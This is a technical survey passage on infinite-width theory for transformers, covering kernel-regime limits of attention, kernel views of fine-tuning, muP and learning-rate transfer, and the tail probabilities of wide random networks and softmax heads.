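All kernel results require a network wide enough that its kernel is close to the infinite-width limit. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) argue in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* that attention falls short of this width by many orders of magnitude.

The form of attention studied here is very simple and has nothing to train. All P training inputs, scaled to length one, are the rows of a matrix X, and the attention step replaces X with XXᵀX. This is attention with raw scores in place of softmax, identity matrices for W_Q, W_K and W_V, and whole training examples as tokens. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of n units then classifies the rows of the result.

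The required width depends on how unevenly the data are spread. Let G = XXᵀ be the matrix of inner products between inputs, and let κ be the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Images vary far more in some directions than in others, so κ is large, about 1,200 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8,700 for CIFAR-10. The attention step cubes the singular values of X, which turns G into G³ and κ into κ³.

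At finite width, the kernel differs from its limit by a random error of order λ₁³ √(P log P/n), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of G. This error has to be small compared with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the limiting kernel, or else the directions in which the data vary least disappear in the noise. That eigenvalue is at least half the cube of the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of G, so the condition becomes

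n ≫ κ⁶ P log P.

For the 60,000 images of MNIST, κ⁶ is 3 × 10¹⁸ and P log P is about 7 × 10⁵, so n has to exceed 10²⁴. For CIFAR-10, n has to exceed 10²⁹. Both bounds are far larger than GPT-3's width of 12,288.

This calculation doesn't justify the word "cannot" in the title. The error formula is an upper bound, so a width above κ⁶ P log P is sufficient, but a smaller width may also be enough. Minoza and colleagues also give κ² P log P as a sufficient width for the same ReLU network without attention. For MNIST that is about 10¹², which is just as impractical, yet they use this network as their example of one that converges at widths up to 4,096.

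The measurements are better evidence than the formula. The table gives the distance between the trained network's predictions and those of its infinite-width limit.

| Dataset | Network | n = 16 | n = 1,024 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST | attention, then ReLU | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | attention, then ReLU | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

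Over these widths, the distance from the limit grows as the network widens with attention, but falls without it. On CIFAR-10, however, the attention model is closer to its limit than the plain network at every width in the table, which is hard to reconcile with a barrier of 24 orders of magnitude. On MNIST, the plain network barely converges either.

The argument doesn't extend to the softmax attention of real transformers. Minoza and colleagues prove a similar amplification for exponentials of the scores without the softmax denominator, where κ grows exponentially instead of cubically. They have no theorem for normalised softmax, and in their tests both softmax and exponential attention came very close to the infinite-width limit. They dismiss this result as degenerate because all the inputs ended up with practically the same features. The set-up probably caused this, since images with unit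 norm and 784 pixels have scores of at most 1/√784 = 0.036, so softmax spreads its weight almost evenly over all 60,000 images and returns roughly their average. Language models differ from this set-up because their tokens attend within one text and their scores are much larger.

The question matters in practice because several methods for tracing a model's output to its training examples assume the kernel regime, as do some safety arguments. In the MNIST experiment, slight adversarial changes to the images switched 28.9% of the most influential training examples from helpful to harmful or the reverse with attention, compared with 3.3% without it. The effect depends on the data. With only the cars and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, the rates were 14.0% with attention and 15.5% without.

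### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

The kernel regime is most likely to hold in fine-tuning, where a pretrained model already has useful features and a small dataset may require only a small change. The tangent kernel can be computed at any weights, including the pretrained ones. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) computed it for RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class.

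Each task is to predict a missing word. To classify a film review, for example, the model reads the review followed by a short sentence with a missing word, and compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" for that word. The table shows accuracy with 64 examples per class for ordinary fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent and for kernel regression with the pretrained model's gradients as features.

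| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (MR) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Entailment between sentences (RTE) | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Entailment between sentences (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Entailment between sentences (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

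A kernel can perform as well as fine-tuning without describing what fine-tuning does, so Malladi and colleagues also tested for linearisation and fixed features. Linearisation means a first-order expansion around the pretrained weights predicts the fine-tuned model's outputs. Fixed features means the gradients stay roughly the same. By their count, the kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of them showed both properties consistently. Kernel behaviour was absent or unreliable on TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) and MPQA (the polarity of short phrases).

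Malladi and colleagues chose generous thresholds by hand, and they advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. They counted the kernel as solving a task if it reached 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning, which on average it failed to do on TREC, MNLI and SNLI. For linearisation, the linear model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They counted features as fixed if the kernel's entries changed by up to twice their size on average, so a kernel whose entries all doubled would have passed.

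In their theory, success depends on the prompt. They prove that fine-tuning has both properties in the infinite-width limit if the pretrained model, as it becomes wider, gets so good at the prompted task that the derivative of the loss with respect to its output goes to zero. The pretrained weights need not be random, but the network has to fit the Tensor Programs framework, its output must stay bounded as width grows, and fine-tuning must still be able to change that output. The theory fits the failures fairly well. The prompt for TREC was only a colon, and the one for MNLI and SNLI produced ungrammatical sentences. Without any prompt, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning reached 16 percentage points on tasks where it was 3 points with a prompt.

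The learning rate also matters. On AG News, the kernel solved the task, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave like a kernel method, probably because the best results came from a larger learning rate. Adam also requires a different kernel, which uses the signs of the gradients and which Malladi and colleagues derived only for early training.

Later work has mostly used the kernel account as an approximation and looked for ways to make it more accurate. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) applies it to training the output layer first and then the whole model. The output weights multiply the gradients of all the layers below, so the first stage changes the kernel for the second.

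Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the pretrained weights and bound the distance between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. The bound grows with training time, so it is informative only for short runs. They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. On CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, λ = 10 reduced the distance from 1.47 to 1.12 and left accuracy at about 80%, while λ = 50 reduced accuracy to 75%. On SST-2, a weak penalty of 0.1 increased the distance from 2.79 to 3.40, and only stronger penalties reduced it. These results suggest that fine-tuning can stay close to linear but does not always do so by default.

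The evidence for larger models is more indirect. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) found an average weight drift below 0.011 when they fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B. This doesn't prove that training was linear, because small changes in billions of weights can add up to a large change in the output. They describe their kernel analysis as a guide to design, not an exact account of training. It predicts that in a model whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, the last positions carry the richest training signal, and sending gradients through only those positions worked well. Under the analysis's strictest assumptions, a single position should be enough, but in practice they used 100 to 500.

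Whether a model's features stay fixed may depend as much on the type of fine-tuning as on the model's size. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares the tangent kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, on 256 samples before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning barely changed the kernel, while supervised fine-tuning on example answers changed it more. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning operates in the lazy regime. However, the measurement covers only the MLP layers, so it doesn't show whether the attention layers also kept their features.

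## Limits in which attention learns features

Whether a very wide network is in the kernel regime depends on how its initial weights and learning rates scale with width. Under some scalings, the hidden representations still change during training, however wide the network is. Attention layers also have such feature-learning limits, but the heads may all become identical or attention may stop learning, depending on whether the key dimension, the number of heads or the depth grows.

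### How large a step each layer can take

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single number x as input,

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼx),

where the input weights wⱼ are standard Gaussians and the readout weights aⱼ have typical size a. Let c be the error signal, which is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. A gradient step with learning rates η_w for the input weights and η_a for the readout weights changes them by

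Δwⱼ = η_w c aⱼ φ̇(wⱼx) x  and  Δaⱼ = η_a c φ(wⱼx).

To first order, the output then changes by

Δf ≈ c η_a Σⱼ φ(wⱼx)² + c η_w x² Σⱼ aⱼ² φ̇(wⱼx)².

Both sums have n nonnegative terms, so nothing cancels. The first sum is of order n and the second of order na². The output therefore stays bounded only if η_a is at most of order 1/n and η_w at most of order 1/(na²). At the maximum η_w, each input weight moves by about η_w a = 1/(na).

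With the usual a = 1/√n, each input weight moves by about 1/√n, or 0.01 in a network with 10,000 hidden units, and in the limit the features don't change. Raising the learning rate to compensate would make the output diverge, because the n small changes all push it in the same direction. With a = 1/n, η_w can be as large as n, and each input weight moves by an amount of order one. The output still changes only by order one, because each hidden unit contributes less to it.

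Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, did this calculation for MLPs of any depth. They called the result the maximal update parametrization, or μP, because it gives every layer the largest step that keeps the network stable. The table gives the scaling with n for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and for Adam. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) added the Adam scaling.

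| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | constant | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate, SGD | n | constant | 1/n |
| Learning rate, Adam | constant | 1/n | 1/n |

The rules differ because Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of its gradient's size. A hidden unit adds up n such changes, all aligned with its inputs, so the learning rate has to fall as 1/n.

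Yang and Hu also compared all scalings in which the weights and the learning rate are powers of n. They proved that if training neither blows up nor leaves the function unchanged, the limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem covers MLPs with tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, trained by SGD for a number of steps that does not depend on n. The standard parametrization, with initial variance 1/n in the output layer and one learning rate for all layers, has a kernel limit. Its learning rate must shrink like 1/n to keep training from blowing up.

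In a kernel limit the features stay random, so fine-tuning a pretrained network works no better than fine-tuning a random one. The kernel account of fine-tuning by Malladi and colleagues therefore assumes that pretraining took place outside the kernel regime. Yang and Hu computed word vectors for US cities and states, and the two groups separated in the feature-learning limit but were placed essentially at random in the kernel limit. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proves that the kernel limit of Adam and similar optimisers also lacks feature learning.

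The feature-learning limit lacks the random function that the NNGP describes, which matters to anyone interested in probabilities over weights. With a = 1/n, the initial output is a sum of n random terms of size 1/n, so it goes to zero. Yang and Hu proved that the output also remains deterministic throughout training, so two very wide networks with different random seeds learn the same function.

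### Why the scores need 1/d

For transformers, μP has one more rule: it divides the attention scores by d instead of √d. *Tensor Programs V* justifies this by the correlation that training creates between queries and keys. The gradient of q · k with respect to the query is the key, and the other way round. One step therefore turns q into q + εk and k into k + εq, for some small number ε, and the new inner product is

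(1 + ε²) q · k + ε(|q|² + |k|²).

At initialisation, q · k is only of order √d, but the second term contains a sum of squares and is about 2εd. With ε = 0.1 and 1/√d scaling, one step changes a score by 2.3 for d = 128 and by 4.5 for d = 512. With 1/d scaling, the change is 0.2 in both cases.

With 1/√d scaling, a score also changes by order one if each entry of q and k moves by only about 1/√d. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan examined this option in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*. In their small vision transformers, they found that the best learning rate transferred across key dimensions from 4 to 64 about equally well with either scaling. But their analysis shows that 1/√d scaling with these smaller updates has no stable limit under SGD, because the gradients passing backward through the network diverge after two or more training steps. They conclude that 1/d is necessary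 to control the backward pass, and that correlation is not the real reason.

This narrows the scope of the non-Gaussian limit of standard attention, in which d goes to infinity with 1/√d scaling. That limit describes random layers that, by this analysis, have no feature-learning limit under SGD. The limit with 1/d scaling does exist, but its attention layers start training as average pooling.

### Key dimension, heads and depth

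Bordelon and colleagues analyse training with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that describes a network by the behaviour of a typical neuron. In the limit, neurons are independent and interact only through averages, such as the inner product of two token vectors divided by the width. These averages obey deterministic equations that depend on the training data. The derivation is not a rigorous proof, and it keeps the batch size, the number of tokens and the number of training steps fixed.

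| What goes to infinity | What becomes deterministic | Heads in a layer | Attention weights W_Q, W_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key dimension d, with 1/d scaling | outputs and every score | identical | learn |
| Number of heads H | outputs and averages over heads | different | learn |
| H and depth L, branches times 1/√L | outputs and averages over heads | different | frozen |
| H and depth L, branches times 1/L | outputs and averages over heads | different | learn |

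When d grows and H stays fixed, all heads in a layer start with scores of zero and obey the same deterministic equations, so they stay identical. A layer with 16 heads then computes only what a single head could. The vision transformers showed this tendency after 2,500 training steps on CIFAR-5M, a large collection of synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10. The variance of attention across heads fell as 1/d² with 1/d scaling but did not fall with 1/√d scaling. Identical heads are a drawback for any task that needs several attention patterns at once, and the extra key dimensions add computation without making the heads more varied.

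If d stays fixed while the number of heads grows, the heads remain different. Each head follows a random trajectory independent of the others, and only averages over heads become deterministic. Hron and colleagues found this at initialisation, and Bordelon and colleagues extend it to training with feature learning. The limit holds for either scaling of the scores. It is harder to use because the d dimensions within a head do not become independent, so the equations must include whole query and key vectors.

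The limit with many heads is essentially impossible to compute, so Bordelon and colleagues approximated it by averaging the outputs of the widest models they trained. They compared this approximation with vision transformers that had two layers, d = 4 and between 16 and 2,048 heads. More heads reduced the loss and its variation between random seeds. Early in training, the squared distance to the approximate limit fell as 1/H, where H is the number of heads. Later in training, it fell more slowly as H increased, so the number of heads needed to get within a given distance of the limit increases with training time.

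Depth involves a trade-off. Suppose each of L layers multiplies its output by a small factor before adding it to the skip connection. At initialisation the outputs are roughly independent, so they add up to √L times the factor. In training, the layers change in a coordinated way to reduce the loss, so changes of size δ in every layer add up to L times the factor times δ.

With a factor of 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, the initial random contributions add up to order one, but the change δ in each layer has to be of order 1/√L to keep the total from exploding. A factor of 1/L allows δ to be of order one, but the initial contributions then add up to only order 1/√L. For 100 layers, the first factor gives a random signal of size 1 and lets each layer change by about 0.1, while the second gives a random signal of about 0.1 and lets each layer change by about 1.

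The 1/√L factor keeps tokens from collapsing onto one direction at initialisation. But in the infinite-depth limit it also freezes the weights inside every attention and MLP layer, although the token vectors still change because many tiny adjustments accumulate. If d also goes to infinity with 1/d scaling, the attention scores start at zero and stay there, so attention remains average pooling throughout training. Only the 1/L factor lets attention layers learn at infinite depth. Bordelon and colleagues found that it also gave a lower loss for the same compute in their deeper vision transformers (up to 32 layers). In another experiment, a 64-layer model with this factor learned more slowly at first than a four-layer one, as its weak initial signal would suggest.

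They also trained language models on C4, a collection of web text, for 10,000 steps with Adam. The base model had eight heads, a key dimension of d = 8 and four layers, and they increased one of these at a time, up to 128 heads, d = 128 or 64 layers. Adding heads helped about equally whether attention scores were scaled by 1/√d or 1/d. Increasing d helped considerably more with 1/√d, which fits the prediction that 1/d makes heads alike. Adding layers gave almost no improvement.

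So the scaling that gives a clean limit in d was the worse choice for these models, but the evidence is limited. As the number of heads grew, the loss levelled off at around 5, a perplexity of about 150, which is far too high for a useful language model. The exact theory also covers only SGD, while the language models used Adam with scalings that Bordelon and colleagues derived from rougher arguments.

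### Infinitely many heads, layers and tokens

Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, give rigorous proofs for a transformer with infinitely many heads and layers and any number of tokens, including infinitely many. Depth becomes a continuous variable t between 0 and 1, and the tokens at depth t form a probability distribution μ over vectors. If Φ(x) is the average output of the heads for a token at position x, the distribution follows the partial differential equation

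∂μ/∂t + div(μ Φ) = 0.

This is the equation of a fluid that moves with velocity Φ and is neither created nor destroyed. Attention computes Φ from all the tokens, so each token's path depends on the others. In an infinitely deep residual MLP, by contrast, each input follows its own ordinary differential equation.

Each depth also has a probability distribution over head parameters, and training changes these distributions. Barboni and colleagues prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps has exactly one solution if the initial value matrices are bounded. It converges to zero training loss if the initial loss is below

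C λ³/P³,

where P is the number of training examples and C a constant without a stated value. The number λ is the smallest eigenvalue, averaged over depth, of the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the value matrices. With ten times as many examples, the initial loss has to be 1,000 times smaller, even if λ stays the same.

Convergence is therefore only local. The proof also keeps the parameters so close to their starting point that λ loses at most half its value, so the convergence theorem applies where features change little, although the model allows them to change a great deal. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) gives a stronger result for MLPs, combining convergence to a global minimum with feature learning under μP.

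The condition λ > 0 is mild for generic data, since with a suitable initialisation it holds with probability one if the tokens are independent draws from a continuous distribution. Text is less generic and can violate an assumption in the proof, which is that no difference between two tokens in one example equals a difference between two tokens in another. Two texts that share two words violate this assumption unless the token vectors also encode position. λ may still be positive for such data, because the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

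Barboni and colleagues study a transformer without the causal mask that language models use. The mask would break symmetries their proofs rely on. The transformer also has no MLP layers, and its head dimension stays fixed as the number of heads grows.

### What finite width and finite data add

Bayesian theories of learning make finite-width networks easier to analyze. Tiberi and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory of Transformers*, let the width n and the number of examples P grow together at a fixed ratio. In their network, the query and key weights are fixed and only the value weights are learned. A path consists of one head from each layer, so H heads per layer and L layers give H^L paths, and the kernel is a weighted sum over pairs of paths.

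If n goes to infinity while P stays fixed, the weights in this sum do not depend on the data and the network is an ordinary NNGP. If the ratio P/n stays fixed instead, the data change the weights and bring the kernel closer to the labels, which improves predictions. Finite width adds a kind of feature learning, even though no head learns where to attend. Tiberi and colleagues also used the theory to find heads that matter little and remove them.

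*Bayes Optimal Learning of Attention-Indexed Models* (Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) introduces the attention-indexed model to study how queries and keys are learned. An attention model with unknown weights generates the data, and the theory gives the lowest average error that any method can reach from a given number of examples. The product of the query and key matrices has about n² unknown entries, so the number of examples must also grow like n². As examples are added, the error can fall abruptly at sharp thresholds. Limits that fix the number of examples P while n goes to infinity cannot contain such thresholds, because P becomes negligible compared with the number of unknowns.

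### Learning rates that carry over from small models

μP has had more influence as a recipe than as a theory. If each layer's updates have the same effect at any width, a learning rate tuned on a narrow model should also suit a wide one. In the standard parametrization it does not: when *Tensor Programs V* widened an MLP from 256 to 8,192 units, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. Under μP it stayed put, both for the MLP and for transformers.

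The paper's largest test tuned a model with 40 million parameters and width 256, then used those settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and width 4,096. The search used 7% as much compute as the final training run. The table compares the result with a new training run of a same-sized model under GPT-3's original settings. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of a text, and LAMBADA tests whether it can guess the last word of a passage.

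| Test | Settings from the small model | Original settings |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.98 | 2.03 |
| WikiText-103 perplexity (lower is better) | 8.56 | 9.13 |
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 72.0% | 66.7% |
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5% | 70.8% |
| LAMBADA, several examples given | 74.7% | 77.1% |

The comparison is confounded because the run with the original settings used a different position encoding by mistake, and the μP model needed higher numerical precision because its training kept diverging. The BERT tests, which took their settings from a 13-million-parameter model, are more convincing. BERT-large (350 million parameters) reached a test loss of 1.683 with the transferred settings, compared with 1.731 with well-tuned published settings. Training diverged when the settings came from a small model without μP.

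Successful transfer does not show that real models are close to their infinite-width limit. If the small model already computed nearly the same function as the large one, there would be no reason to train the large one. The best learning rate must therefore converge much faster with width than the function does, which *Tensor Programs V* notes but does not explain.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation that splits the reduction in loss into two parts. The first changes little with width and determines the best learning rate, while the second improves with width but is nearly flat around that learning rate. In Llama-style transformers trained on WikiText-103, the learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal for all larger widths. Transfer is therefore evidence about the first part only, and provides little information about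 the finer details of what a network computes, which may include its rare outputs.

### Where the recipe fails

The strongest challenge to the theory behind μP comes from *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025). Kosson and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, is what makes the learning rate transfer in long training runs. *Tensor Programs V* had listed weight decay among the settings that do not transfer, because the right amount of regularisation depends on the data as well as the model.

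The argument starts from the identity that the relative change in a layer's output equals the relative change in its weights times an alignment ratio, which measures how much better the update lines up with the layer's inputs than the weights do. Random weights are almost unrelated to the inputs, while updates are computed from the inputs, so μP assumes a ratio of order √n for a layer of width n. A layer m times as wide then needs relative weight changes √m times smaller to produce the same relative change in output. In LLaMA models, however, the ratio quickly fell to about one at every width, and from then on wide and narrow layers needed equal relative weight changes.

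In the usual version of the optimiser AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is now the strength of the weight decay. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth from the updates, and the relative weight change per step settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ). μP divides η by m, so if λ stays the same, the relative changes at width 2,048 are a quarter the size of those at width 128. Multiplying λ by m keeps ηλ, and therefore the relative changes, the same across widths. In runs with up to a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text, the learning rate transferred well only with this second version, known as independent weight decay.

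For most of training, then, weight decay cancels the scaling that μP prescribes. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and they were able to largely replace it with a stronger warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. They attribute the assumption's failure to batches that are large compared with the width. The theorems hold the batch size fixed while the width goes to infinity, so the batch becomes small compared with the width.

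Short experiments don't show this effect. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tested three learning rates at widths 256 and 1,024, and the same rate worked for both widths, with or without weight decay. But the runs lasted only 2,000 steps, too few for weight decay to take effect at the larger width.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports more mixed results for weight decay. Weight decay made the loss of large models easier to predict from small ones, but in runs with a fixed number of steps it also widened the gap to the best achievable loss at large width. It did not fix an unstable parametrization, and hyperparameters transferred reliably without it under a standard parametrization with corrected embedding and attention layers. Transfer became less robust in the compute-optimal setting,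 where larger models also train on more data. Developers usually scale language models this way, but theorems that fix the number of steps do not cover it.

μP covers width but not depth. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate tuned on an image classifier of width 128 with 12 layers worked well on ImageNet for wider models of similar depth, but a substantially deeper model trained with μP underfitted the data. CompleteP, which Dey and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by multiplying each layer's contribution by 1/L, the same factor that lets attention keep learning in the infinite-depth limit. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends CompleteP with rules for adjusting the learning rate, weight decay and Adam's other settings when the batch size or training length changes.

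*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) removes some of the assumptions by changing the architecture. The transformer normalises its weights to control their size and needs no weight decay. The paper measures the alignment between weights and activations instead of assuming it, and reports that the learning rate transfers well across width, depth and the number of training tokens. Its correction for the number of tokens uses an exponent of about 1/3, which comes from experiments and has no theoretical derivation yet.

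## Tail probabilities over random weights

For a fixed input, the tail probability is the probability, over random weights, that a network's output exceeds a high threshold t. Limit laws for wide networks give a limiting value for this probability, because they describe the output's whole distribution at infinite width. Most of the theorems behind these laws establish only convergence in distribution, meaning that for each fixed t, the probability approaches its limiting value as the width n grows. They don't establish how wide the network must be for the limit to be a good approximation, and the required width can depend on t.

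Suppose the output of a random network of width n is Gaussian, except that one network in n produces a catastrophically large value. The output still converges in distribution to a Gaussian as n grows, because the exceptions become rarer. At n = 1,000, however, about one network in a thousand exceeds a threshold that the Gaussian gives a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding. The absolute error is only about 0.001, but the Gaussian estimate is too low by a factor of about 1,000.

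### What a convergence rate guarantees

A known rate of convergence helps estimate a tail probability only if the error is small compared with that probability. If theory bounds the error by 1/√n, where n is the width, the bound drops below one in a million only when n exceeds 10¹². At GPT-3's width of 12,288, the bound is about 0.009.

The 2026 bounds for Tensor Programs by Agazzi and colleagues have this rate, but measure the error in the Wasserstein distance of order p. This distance pairs outcomes of the finite network with outcomes of its Gaussian limit as closely as possible, then takes the p-th root of the average p-th power of the gaps. If all hidden layers have width n and the nonlinearities are Lipschitz (their slopes are bounded), the distance is at most c/√n for every p ≥ 1.

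Such a bound does constrain the tail. If the network's output exceeds t, then either its Gaussian partner exceeds t − δ or the two are more than δ apart. By Markov's inequality,

P(output > t) ≤ P(Gaussian > t − δ) + (c/(δ√n))ᵖ.

For a threshold that the Gaussian exceeds once in a million draws and a δ of 0.1 standard deviations, the first term is about 1.6 in a million. If c were 1, the second term would fall below one in a million at n = 10¹⁴ for p = 1, at n = 10⁸ for p = 2 and at n = 10⁵ for p = 4. However, c cannot decrease as p increases, and its value is unknown, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a one-in-a-million event at any particular width.

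The theorem covers only attention heads that divide the scores by d, so it would not apply to standard attention even if the constant were known. The extension to attention also assumes that the limiting Gaussian vectors are linearly independent. Two such attention layers in a row, without a mask or a skip connection, violate this assumption if their query and key matrices are independent, because the first layer gives every token the same vector in the limit.

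### Large deviations in wide MLPs

Large-deviation theory addresses rare events directly. It deals with events whose probability shrinks like exp(−nI) as n grows, and it computes the exponent I, called the rate function. Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, proved such a result for MLPs with Gaussian weights and Lipschitz nonlinearities, including ReLU. It concerns outputs of size √n:

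P(|f(x)| > z√n) ≈ exp(−n I(z)), with I(z) = min over v of [z²/(2v) + J(v)].

Here v is the variance of the output once the hidden layers are fixed, and J(v) measures how improbable it is for the hidden layers to produce this variance. A large output can come from an unusual draw of the last-layer weights, from hidden layers that happen to amplify the input, or from both. The minimum corresponds to the most likely combination.

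For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, σ² = 2 and pre-activations of variance one, the typical value of v is 1. The Gaussian limit fixes v at this value and gives the exponent z²/2, or 0.5 at z = 1. The most likely way to reach z = 1 instead raises v to 2.1 and has the exponent 0.314. At n = 100, z = 1 means an output ten standard deviations from zero, and its probability is of order exp(−31) instead of exp(−50), which is about 10⁸ times larger. This comparison is rough because large-deviation results do not determine the constants in front of the exponential.

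An output with a one-in-a-million probability under the Gaussian limit is much less extreme than this when n is large. It lies 4.9 standard deviations from zero, so z is only 0.15 at n = 1,000. Averaging the Gaussian tail over the random variance v gives a true probability of 1.35 in a million, which the Gaussian limit underestimates by about a quarter. At n = 12,288 the discrepancy is about 3%. The Gaussian limit can therefore be quite accurate for rare outputs of a shallow, wide MLP, though the convergence theorems can't guarantee this.

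*Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation* (Vogel, 2024) extended a theorem by Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi from bounded nonlinearities to those that grow at most linearly, for a finite set of inputs. Macci and colleagues then filled a gap in Vogel's proof and extended the result to the whole output function on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Vogel points out that linear growth is the borderline case. If φ is ReLU, the average of exp(λφ(u)²) over a Gaussian u is finite for small positive λ. If φ grows faster than linearly, this average is infinite for every positive λ, and large deviations no longer have probabilities exponentially small in n.

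In *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks*, Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026) proved the first large deviation principle for convolutional networks as the number of channels goes to infinity. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published one for softmax attention, though Macci and colleagues list attention among the architectures to which their method might extend. *Phase Transitions in Attention* uses a large-deviation argument for the attention scores, but it keeps only the Gaussian term of the resulting expansion and so has no theorem about the tail of the output.

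In all the proved cases, the variance of the output given the hidden layers converges to a constant as the network widens. In a standard attention head, this variance stays random, so the tail probability at a fixed threshold differs from a Gaussian's even at infinite width.

### A softmax head with two tokens

The scale-mixture law of Sakai and colleagues makes it possible to compute this difference. In the earlier two-token example, the output Y of a head has variance V = a² + (1 − a)² for a given attention weight a. In terms of the difference D between the two scores, which is Gaussian with variance two,

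V(D) = ½ (1 + tanh²(D/2)).

Averaging the Gaussian tail over D gives

P(|Y| > t) = ∫ 2Q(t/√V(D)) · exp(−D²/4)/√(4π) dD,

where Q(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds u. The mean of V is 0.637, so Y has a standard deviation of 0.798. Numerical integration gives these two-sided probabilities:

| Threshold in standard deviations | Softmax head | Gaussian of equal variance | Ratio |
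|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0464 | 0.0455 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.0035 | 0.0027 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 |
| 6 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 30 |

At two standard deviations, the Gaussian tail probability is off by 2%, about the sampling error in a simulation with 50,000 draws, so someone comparing histograms there would conclude that the Gaussian fits. At six standard deviations, it is off by a factor of 30, but seeing a single output that extreme would take about 17 million draws on average.

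The extra probability comes from draws in which one token receives nearly all the attention, so averaging no longer reduces the variance of the values. The larger of the two attention weights is above 0.9 in 12% of all draws, but in about 85% of those where the output exceeds six standard deviations.

More heads reduce the discrepancy. With 96 heads, as in GPT-3, the Gaussian's error at six standard deviations is about 6% in this example. But for any fixed number of heads, the ratio grows without limit as the threshold rises.

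### Why the tail is still sub-Gaussian

Softmax also limits how heavy the tail can become. The attention weights are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values, and its standard deviation given the weights cannot exceed the largest standard deviation among the values. If v is the largest variance, then V ≤ v whatever the scores are, and

P(|Y| > t) ≤ 2Q(t/√v) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2v)).

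A distribution whose tail obeys such a bound is called sub-Gaussian. In the two-token example, v = 1, and the first bound gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ at six standard deviations, about 29 times the true probability. For large t, the logarithm of the true tail behaves like −0.5t², as the bound's does, because V comes arbitrarily close to 1 with positive probability. For the Gaussian of equal variance, it behaves like −0.785t².

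The bound is very loose when there are many tokens. For 2,048 uncorrelated tokens with independent scores of variance one, the mean of V is about 0.0013, roughly 750 times smaller than the bound of 1.

The argument requires only that W_V is Gaussian and independent of the inputs and the scores, so it holds at any width for a head's output before W_O. The argument also holds at any depth in a random network if layer normalisation fixes the length of every token vector before the attention layer. The bound fails after multiplication by W_O at finite width, because the variance then depends on the squared length of the head's output, which is unbounded.

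Replacing softmax with the raw scores, as Hron and colleagues did in most of their experiments, removes the protection altogether. The variance in the two-token example becomes V = g₁² + g₂², where g₁ and g₂ are the two scores. This sum has an exponential distribution with mean 2, and the output then follows a Laplace distribution:

P(|Y| > t) = exp(−t).

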